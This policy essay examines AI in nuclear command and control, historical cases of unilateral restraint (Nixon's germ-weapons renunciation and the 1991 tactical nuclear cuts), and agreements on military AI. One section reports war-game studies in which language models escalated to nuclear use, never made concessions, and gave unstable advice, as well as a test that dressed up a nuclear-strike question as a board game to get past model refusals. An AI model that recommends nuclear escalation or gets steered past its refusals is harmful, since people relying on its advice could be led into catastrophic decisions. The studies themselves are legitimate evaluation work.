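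Shanahan publicly rejected AI in nuclear command soon after Lowther and McGiffin's article. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, claims that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. Lowther and McGiffin's idea appears to be such a proposal, unless a choice the president made months earlier counts as the decision.

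### Retaliation does not have to be fast

A country with a secure second strike does not have to answer an attack within minutes to be able to answer at all, so the argument from speed does not apply to it. Its submarines at sea would survive the attack and could retaliate an hour or a week later. A rival that automates its own launches might respond sooner if attacked, but it would be no better protected against those submarines.

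A state whose second-strike forces would survive an attack therefore gains nothing by delegating launch to a machine. The first condition for falling behind, that the capability would have given an advantage even after allowing for its dangers, is not met. Such a state can renounce automated launch unilaterally, without trusting its rival or inspecting anything, because it would be better off without the automation even if it knew that the rival had it.

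Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody is left to order their use, which was the problem Perimeter addressed. But people can solve this problem without software that launches missiles. The United States has a line of presidential successors and airborne command posts. Each British prime minister writes letters, kept in safes aboard the country's missile submarines, that tell the commanders what to do if no government is left. These arrangements carry risks, since an officer might wrongly conclude that the government is gone.

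Launching early would keep the missiles in silos from being destroyed and make the retaliation larger. A country whose submarines can already devastate the attacker gains little deterrence from the larger retaliation. It could also scrap its silo missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* takes no position on whether the United States should, but points out that a country without such missiles would not have to launch on warning.

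The reply to the argument from speed is much weaker for a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might find. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers have standing orders, but the law shows why a vulnerable state might want a response that does not wait for its leader.

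Perimeter may have made a hasty Soviet launch less likely. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who were sure their forces would retaliate had less reason to act on an uncertain warning. A human chain of command that could survive an attack would give leaders the same reassurance.

### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded a training tape into a live computer. Fighter planes took off before officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing.

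On June 3, 1980, a failing computer chip put false numbers into American warning messages, and displays showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. The displays in different command centers disagreed, and the sensors had detected no attack.

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

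AI might have helped with some of these false alarms. Even simple error-checking software could have caught the faulty numbers in 1980, and a programmer could write Petrov's point about five missiles into a rule. The 1979 case is much harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that a realistic training tape contains the data that the sensors would produce in a real attack. An AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because finding the mistake required looking outside that data.

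### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects a real attack 99.9 percent of the time, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days, it would be expected to produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would signal a real attack.

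These numbers are illustrative, and the assumed false-alarm rate is lower than that of 1979 and 1980, when the United States had two serious false alarms within seven months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The system detects every real attack | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
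| A crisis raises the chance of attack to one in 1,000 a day | 91% |
| A second, independent sensor of the same quality also gives the alarm | 99% |
| The second sensor agrees, but one false alarm in 100 has a cause that fools both | 50% |

Better detection makes almost no difference here. Adding a second sensor helps a great deal, but only if its mistakes have different causes from the first sensor's. Even a rare shared fault removes most of the benefit, and software that merges every sensor's data into one verdict can introduce such a fault. A warning officer might then think that several sensors agree when one program has misread all their data.

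The crisis row depends heavily on a political judgment about how likely an attack is. No country has ever attacked another nuclear power with nuclear weapons, so an AI has no record from which to learn that likelihood. People would have to estimate it, and they may overestimate the danger when frightened.

With the original numbers, a machine that launched at every alarm would start about a hundred wars by mistake for each real attack it responded to. If a rival built such a machine, those odds would not improve for anyone else.

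### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

The case for unilaterally renouncing automated launch depends on having nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Shanahan warns that AI able to reliably locate missile submarines or mobile launchers would undermine confidence in retaliation and increase the temptation to strike first. A rival's AI could then endanger a state that kept launch decisions under human control, even if that AI had no role in the rival's nuclear command.

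Submarines are hard to find because radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater. Navies depend mainly on sound to detect them, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. AI could search recordings from many sensors for faint patterns that human analysts would miss.

False alarms protect a submarine, at least at first, because almost all of the ocean around it is empty. A navy might divide an ocean into 100,000 squares, one of which contains a submarine. If its software recognizes the right square 99 percent of the time and wrongly flags one empty square in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false contacts along with the real one. If better AI reduced the false alarms to one empty square in a million, about nine in ten contacts would be real. Reducing false alarms could therefore matter more than building more sensitive sensors, and outsiders would have trouble seeing that progress.

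An attacker also needs to find every submarine at about the same time. If eight are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each, it has only a 66 percent chance of destroying all eight. That assumes the eight chances are independent, but a discovery that exposed one submarine might expose every submarine of the same design.

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines because satellites and drones can photograph roads and forests, but the launchers can still hide, move and use decoys. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a study commissioned by the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and AI can examine far more images than people can. China and Russia rely on mobile launchers for part of their deterrent, so they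 have more reason than the United States to worry about these advances.

Automated launch would be a poor response to a rival that can find these weapons. It would let a threatened state fire before it lost them, but the risk of false alarms would remain. Quieter submarines, more launchers, decoys and better communications would again give the state time to wait. As the Modern War Institute essay suggested, AI could help hide weapons as well as find them.

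A state that promises to keep humans in charge of launches can still study submarine detection, partly to learn how exposed its own fleet is. But a rival may see that research as preparation for a first strike.

### Faster advice in a conventional war

A rival might also use AI to prepare options in minutes while the other side's staff needs hours. In a conventional war, the faster side might then destroy radars or air bases before the slower side had agreed on a response. A state could lose this way if it kept AI out of all military planning, or even just out of every system connected with nuclear command, because many of those systems also serve conventional forces.

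Speed is also dangerous, because a nuclear war is more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI with authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If the same satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy might mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

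Faster analysis can also help a leader who wants to wait. If AI confirms in one minute what would take officers four, the president has three more minutes to think. A state that refuses AI in warning systems gives up that possible benefit, whatever its rival does. The benefit depends on how the state's armed forces use the time, since they could launch sooner instead.

### Nuclear crises played by AI models

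Nobody outside government has been able to study an AI advising a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have used war games instead. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of five language models from 2023, each of which ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The models could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of their instructions to the models had probably affected the results.

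Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, tested newer models in 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced its own move and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

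The most quoted result, 95 percent, is a share of games, not decisions. Payne's paper uses the figure for two findings. In 95 percent of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Battlefield nuclear weapons were also used in 95 percent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives this second figure as at least one weapon used in 20 of the 21 games. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. The one game without nuclear use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, where neither side went beyond signaling in 40 turns.

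| Model | Games in which it reached the level of battlefield nuclear use | Games in which it reached the level of threats against cities | Games that it took to all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Even the figures for battlefield use may be too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat against cities above a battlefield strike, and he counts everything from a battlefield strike upward as nuclear use, so a side that only made the threat could count as having used a weapon. Nuclear use was also uncommon as a share of decisions. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, no model chose options at or above the level of battlefield use in more than 11 percent of its actions.

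The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. In one scenario, the players were told that failure to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne also built in accidents that could raise a nuclear-level action by one to three steps but never lower it. The LessWrong critique counts 46 such accidents. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

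Two findings are still worrying. The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 reached the level of battlefield use in only 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects.

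The models' nuclear actions also usually failed to make their opponents de-escalate. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear use, but in Payne's paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals short of use. The rate for battlefield use and above was 18 percent.

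We cannot infer from these games how likely a real government with AI advisers would be to use nuclear weapons. No humans played the same game, so we do not know whether people would have been more careful. Real leaders can also consult allies and look for a compromise that is not on a list, and they may fear for their families. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are more useful as evidence about AI advice.

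Jensen and colleagues looked at advice more directly. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on decision systems for the US government. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

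The same model's recommendations often changed when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. A leader who asked once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

A model's advice on nuclear use can depend even on the language of the prompt. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a one-move game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear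 use, and the prompt deliberately left out civilians and morality. The launch rates therefore do not predict what models would advise in a real crisis, but they show that the person who writes the question may strongly influence the advice.

### When a human sees only what the machine selected

A state can keep a promise that a human will make the final decision even if that human's only information comes from software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a command chain in which software does everything from reading the sensors to recommending a response with high confidence. The leader then says yes or no.

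Leaders in that position would probably agree with the machine too often. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's conclusion over one's own judgment, and time pressure makes it worse. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that its system had classified as a missile, killing the two crew members. Humans could have stopped the launch, but the British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

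Petrov and the American officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could check the warnings in ways that a president given a single recommendation could not. If software replaces the sensor stations' separate reports with one probability, it removes the information that showed those alarms were false.

The options a leader is shown can limit a decision as much as the facts can. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses written by an algorithm, with no room for a creative solution. A president shown three kinds of strike may not think of calling the other side's leader or waiting for more information.

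AI can also influence a nuclear decision without anyone intending it to. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarize reports about an enemy's troops, and the summary might end up in a briefing on nuclear options. Shanahan considers language models too unreliable for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wants American leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in such assessments. The president would then know to ask where the summary came from, though it could still be wrong.

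Human control needs practical safeguards as well as a promise, as Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues. Leaders need advisers who can explain where AI shaped a recommendation, warning data that has not passed through the same software, and options that include waiting. A state can adopt all of these without its rival's cooperation. They cost money and slow decisions somewhat, but they don't require the state to give up any weapons. Waiting is safe only if the state's forces and communications can survive an attack, so a government that wants a human to decide should pay to make them survivable before it pays for faster software.

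## What happened when one side gave up a weapon first

Presidents Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush each gave up weapons before the Soviet Union had agreed to do the same. Nixon ended the US biological weapons program in November 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly built a much larger one. Bush withdrew most of America's tactical nuclear weapons in September 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Both cases are harder to interpret than they look, though skeptics of restraint can cite the first and supporters the second.

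### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate." The following February he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Research on defenses continued. According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, the offensive program Nixon gave up had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort.

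According to Tucker's *Farewell to Germs*, the Nixon administration's main military argument for giving up biological weapons was that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Biological weapons were also slow to act, and their effects depended on the weather.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Henry Kissinger, argued that the United States could already destroy any enemy and had little to gain from biological weapons, a second means of mass killing that was cheap enough for poorer states. In the 1960s the U.S. armed forces had tested germ weapons at sea and found that an aircraft could spread an agent over a huge area. By Meselson's reasoning, the tests' success was a problem because it showed weaker states what they could do.

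Nixon also had political reasons for giving up biological weapons. Critics were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological program, but Nixon overruled them. He kept the chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more, and promised only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating ones first.

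Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union initially opposed the idea but changed its position in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972.

### What the Soviet Union did

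The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but the program had stalled by the late 1960s, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, so few Soviet microbiologists understood the new molecular biology. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. One scientist from the program later said the military command had considered closing it.

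Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership decided to build a new program around genetic engineering instead. Zilinskas gives two men much of the credit. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, needed an answer for colleagues who saw no use for them. Ovchinnikov could offer him the argument that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new pathogens.

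Much of this account is inference, because the Soviet documents are still secret and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed were not senior enough to have taken part in the decision.

A top-secret edict in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organization. Leitenberg and Zilinskas explain that it managed Ferment, a program to engineer pathogens that had never existed in nature. A second program, Ekology, worked on diseases of livestock and crops. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000, about half of everyone who worked on Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet government was already building weapons that the BWC would outlaw when its diplomats signed the treaty.

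Zilinskas and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the Soviet armed forces meant to use the biological weapons. The scientists knew only what they had heard from military colleagues. In a nuclear war with the United States, smallpox or plague could kill survivors of the explosions and slow recovery. Many of the scientists named China as the target because its population was so large. Against China, a disease that did not spread easily would have been safer for the Soviet Union, because the two countries shared a long border. The program developed a way to mass-produce the Marburg virus, for which there was no vaccine.

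### The Sverdlovsk outbreak and the defectors

In early April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores. The wind carried them over part of the city and several villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. The authorities said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The US government challenged that explanation in March 1980 but could not disprove it. Meselson, who looked into the case for years, thought the meat story was plausible.

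Two local pathologists had quietly kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city. Their study, published in *Science* in 1994, found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on April 2, 1979. The disaster killed dozens of Soviet citizens but did not end the program, and the Soviet Union moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

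Solid evidence about the whole program came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989, and British and American intelligence officers questioned him at length. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the BWC and tried to close the program. The Defense Ministry kept its own institutes secret, although Russia had promised to let Western visitors in. According to Zilinskas, Russia withdrew the admission after Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999 and has since claimed that all the Soviet work was defensive.

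### Did American deception encourage Moscow?

The Soviet Union may have believed that Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons, and the United States may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US intelligence analyst, has written that the FBI and CIA used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ program. One was Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence.

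Leitenberg and Zilinskas consider this "a horrendous mistake", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of their book. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their view that, at a minimum, Soviet officials seem to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. Leitenberg and Zilinskas write only that the deception "may have led" to the massive expansion of the anthrax program.

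The deception is a much weaker explanation for the program as a whole. In August 1967, more than two years before Nixon's announcement, a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological program. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology and Smirnov wanted to save his directorate, whatever the Americans were doing. Zilinskas's 2016 list of six factors behind the Soviet decision does not include American deception.

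Soviet officials also had other material to misread. In 1970 a US Army journal printed an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet officers would probably have taken this as a sign of official approval, because such an article in a Soviet journal would have been one. The KGB told scientists in the program that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. The Soviet government had itself been falsely accusing the United States of germ warfare since 1949, according to Leitenberg's U.S. House of Representatives testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

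The United States tried to prove that it had stopped. It let journalists watch as it destroyed its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. Seeing the buildings could not rule out that the work had moved to a university or a drug company, as Soviet officials suspected. In 1975 a Senate committee disclosed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. That was far from an arsenal, but it would have confirmed such suspicions.

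The false reports probably helped supporters of the Soviet program win arguments and may help explain how much anthrax the program produced. We can't tell whether Moscow would have held back if it had believed Nixon. Zilinskas thinks the American decision may have helped the Soviet officers who saw no need for germ weapons, so the outcome was perhaps less certain than it looks now. But this was not a fair test of whether one country's restraint leads another to hold back, since one part of the American government was apparently contradicting the president.

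### What the United States lost by stopping

The Soviet Union outpaced the United States in biological weapons. American officials suspected a violation from 1980 but had no solid evidence of the full program until Pasechnik defected, about 18 years after the edict that created Biopreparat. In the repeated game described earlier, with one-year periods, a delay that long makes cheating worthwhile for any government that values next year's payoff at less than about 94 percent of this year's.

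It is much harder to find any harm that the United States suffered from having no germ weapons. Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union used its program to attack the United States or to extract a concession from it. Nuclear deterrence still worked as Nixon had expected. When American officials learned the truth about the Soviet program, they didn't restart their own, which suggests they did not think the lack of germ weapons had done the country much harm.

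Ignorance of the Soviet program was more dangerous than the lack of germ weapons. Zilinskas judges that all the NATO countries were poorly prepared for a biological attack. The United States ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, when the Soviet Union had already turned the virus into a weapon. American germ weapons would not have protected anyone from that virus, but better intelligence could have led to more vaccines and detectors. A hawk could argue, with some merit, that a country with its own weapons program would have understood the threat sooner, but threat assessment under a purely defensive program could have supplied much of the same knowledge.

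The risk could have been large even though nothing happened. If a nuclear war had started, Soviet germ weapons might have killed millions of people who survived the first attack. If germ weapons had been decisive, the United States would have had far less than 18 years to respond. For example, a weapon that could disable American nuclear forces without warning would have removed the threat Nixon was relying on. But in that case his advisers' first argument would have failed too, and he would probably have kept the program.

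### The nuclear cuts of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons have shorter ranges than the missiles that Moscow and Washington aim at each other's territory, and armies planned to use them on or near the battlefield. In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) calls Bush's announcement of September 27, 1991, "unilateral-reciprocal". The United States would act on its own, but it challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

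| Date | Leader | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| September 27, 1991 | Bush | Scrap all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. Take tactical weapons off ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. |
| October 5, 1991 | Gorbachev | Scrap nuclear artillery shells, land mines and short-range missile warheads. Take tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and pull back air-defense warheads. |
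| January 28, 1992 | Bush | Further cuts, mainly to programs for new long-range weapons. |
| January 29, 1992 | Yeltsin | Confirm Gorbachev's promises. Scrap a third of the naval tactical warheads and half of those for air defense and aircraft. |

Perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons left service as a result, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. The number is uncertain because outsiders never knew how many the Soviet Union had. Koch notes that the whole US nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest reduction ever in so short a time.

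The promises were not legally binding and came with no inspections. Russia said it had brought all tactical warheads home from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992, but no outsider has confirmed how many it then destroyed. A crew can take a warhead off a ship, store it in a depot and load it again later, and satellites cannot count warheads inside a bunker. In 2004 a senior State Department official said publicly that Russia did not seem to have kept all its promises. Russia replied that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations.

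### Why the Soviet answer came so fast

Bush and Gorbachev both feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the republics were breaking away with thousands of small nuclear weapons on their soil. Bush's offer gave Gorbachev a good reason to collect them and made the decision easier to defend at home, because the Americans were giving up weapons too.

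Many of the weapons had also lost their purpose, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, had dissolved that July. American nuclear shells in Germany could now reach only targets in Germany and in countries that were no longer enemies. The Soviet Union had wanted limits on American naval weapons for years, and Bush was offering to remove the tactical ones from ships without negotiating.

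Skipping the negotiation saved a lot of time. The two countries had taken nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed in July 1991. Bush's letters reached a few heads of government on the morning of his announcement, and he telephoned Gorbachev the same day. Koch notes that this left no time for detailed consultation. It also left little time for officials on either side to object.

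Gorbachev's quick reply is weaker evidence that one side's restraint encourages the other's than it seems, because his government had already begun to withdraw tactical warheads from Eastern Europe and might have collected many of the others without any American gesture. Bush probably affected the timing and scale of the Soviet cuts, but it is less clear that he changed what the Soviet leadership wanted.

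The United States did fall behind in numbers. American government estimates have put Russia's tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States. More than thirty years after the announcements, American officials still do not know how fully Russia kept its promises. The United States could reverse its own decision, but only slowly. In 2018 the Pentagon cited Russia's larger arsenal when it proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy, and it does not expect the missile to be in service before the 2030s.

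Strategists disagree about whether this gap matters. Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, and some think its many small weapons make those threats more believable. But Russia could also threaten NATO with its long-range forces, and the United States could respond to either kind of attack with its own. It is hard to show that a few hundred more American nuclear shells in Europe would have changed any Russian decision.

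Bush was more careful with weapons that could be decisive. Koch reports that only two of Bush's proposals required Soviet reciprocity, a dialogue between the two governments and a formal agreement that became START II. That treaty, which never took effect, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the weapons best suited to a surprise attack on an opponent's silos.

### What carries over to AI

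Nixon and Bush gave up weapons that their own advisers thought the United States could do without, so neither case shows what happens when a state gives up a weapon it badly needs. Both are therefore a poor guide to AI for cyber operations or intelligence, which armed forces want to use every day. They are a better guide to automated nuclear launch, because a state with secure second-strike forces also has another way to deter an attack.

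The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent for detecting secret AI projects. Tens of thousands of people worked on the program and an accident exposed part of it, yet the United States needed a defector to learn its size. A secret AI project would need large computers, which are hard to hide, but it could run on computers that also do ordinary commercial work. AI develops so quickly that even one year of not knowing about a rival's project could matter more than several years did in the 1970s.

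The cuts of 1991 depended partly on the weapons being physical objects. A general can order nuclear shells returned and count them as they arrive, but a state that deletes a military AI system cannot show that it kept no copy. Still, the fear of losing control that moved Bush and Gorbachev could also affect governments that distrust their own AI systems, and might give each a reason to withdraw a dangerous system even without proof that the other had done so.

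The American deception is the mistake that applies most directly to AI. Intelligence agencies like to make a rival waste money or overestimate the threat it faces, and a government that has given up an AI weapon may be tempted to hint that it still has one. If it does, rival officials who want to build such a weapon will have evidence to show their leaders.

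## How rivals agree to hold back, and what they have agreed on military AI

Nixon and Bush each acted first and left Moscow to decide whether to follow. Rivals can also agree beforehand to hold back together. Such agreements range from similar sentences in two press releases to treaties under which both sides destroy missiles. The agreements on military AI are all near the weak end.

### Four forms of mutual restraint

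| Form | What it asks | What it reveals | If one side breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Each government announces a similar principle | Only what each is willing to say | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
| Confidence-building measures | Each shares information or answers a phone, but keeps all its forces | What each chooses to report | The information stops, which may itself be a warning |
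| Limits on use | Each may own a weapon but promises not to use it, or not in certain ways | Very little before a war | The other side can respond in kind, after the harm |
| Limits on capability | Each scraps a weapon or promises not to build it | Often numbers and locations, sometimes designs | The other side can rebuild, if it finds out in time |

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces. The best known is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which came out of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One of Khrushchev's messages during the crisis took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form, and the two governments set up the line the next year. During the 1967 Middle East war, an American carrier launched aircraft to help the USS Liberty, an intelligence ship under attack, and President Johnson used the line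 to tell Moscow where they were going. Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the planes were on their way to bomb Egypt.

According to War on the Rocks (2026), the line led to a 1987 agreement between the superpowers to set up permanent centers for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' work to cyber crises. Such measures are easy to abandon. When Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness, nobody could make it continue.

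The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. Many governments kept large stocks and reserved the right to retaliate. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019 after failing to change Russia's behavior.

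These forms of agreement differ in how much a state gives up, but those that require more don't necessarily do more good. The Biological Weapons Convention limits capability, but the Soviet Union ignored it for two decades. A call on a hotline could prevent a war without limiting either side's capabilities.

### Why enemies agree to anything

Neither side in a rivalry wants a war that starts by mistake. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted in War on the Rocks, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and of escalating conflicts. War on the Rocks also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. It gives no details, so it is hard to judge how close the two countries came to war. When a state acts on a false report, its rival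 can suffer as much as it does, so each has a reason to want the other's systems to work well.

Rivals can also cooperate against third parties. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. With AI, the third parties include criminals and terrorists. If a gang used a Chinese model to break into an American power company, Washington might blame Beijing. A quick denial from Beijing could help, but only to a limited extent, because Beijing would also deny an attack it had ordered.

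A government may also fear losing control of its own AI. Unlike the danger from an enemy's weapon, this danger does not depend on who owns the system. If two rival governments both believe that a badly controlled system could harm everyone, their situation is closer to the Stag Hunt than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gains from helping the other to be careful. But one may believe this less strongly than the other. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

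### Promises about nuclear launch

Governments have found it easiest to promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. The word "informing" arguably extends the promise beyond the launch order to the software that interprets a warning or drafts a president's options.

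The United States included the same promise in the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it presented in The Hague in February 2023. The final version, published that November, left it out but kept general good practices: senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, operators should understand their systems, and the armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which is not legally binding. China and Russia have not, so it mostly records agreement among the United States and its partners.

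In September 2024, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document that repeated the nuclear promise. China did not endorse it, but two months later, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Lima wording covers only the decision, not the software that informs it. China may have accepted it for that reason, or because it preferred a bilateral statement to a document that others had written.

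In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. In the resolution, which is not binding, the Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to affirm that these systems would remain under human control. More than 100 states voted for it and fewer than ten against, but those against included the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals.

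The resolution's scope is a more likely reason for a government to vote against it than a wish to let a machine launch missiles, since Washington had already made the central promise. American commanders want to use AI in warning and planning, and a text about the whole command system invites questions about those uses. States that keep their command systems secret may also dislike the General Assembly asking about them.

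Perry World House (2026), a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments disavow automated launch fairly easily but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The closest thing the United States has to a formal commitment is a domestic law from December 2024, in which Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Congress can repeal the law only by voting to do so.

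### The dialogue and the incident channel

Before Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries could notify each other of security incidents involving AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the two teams discussed AI alongside trade.

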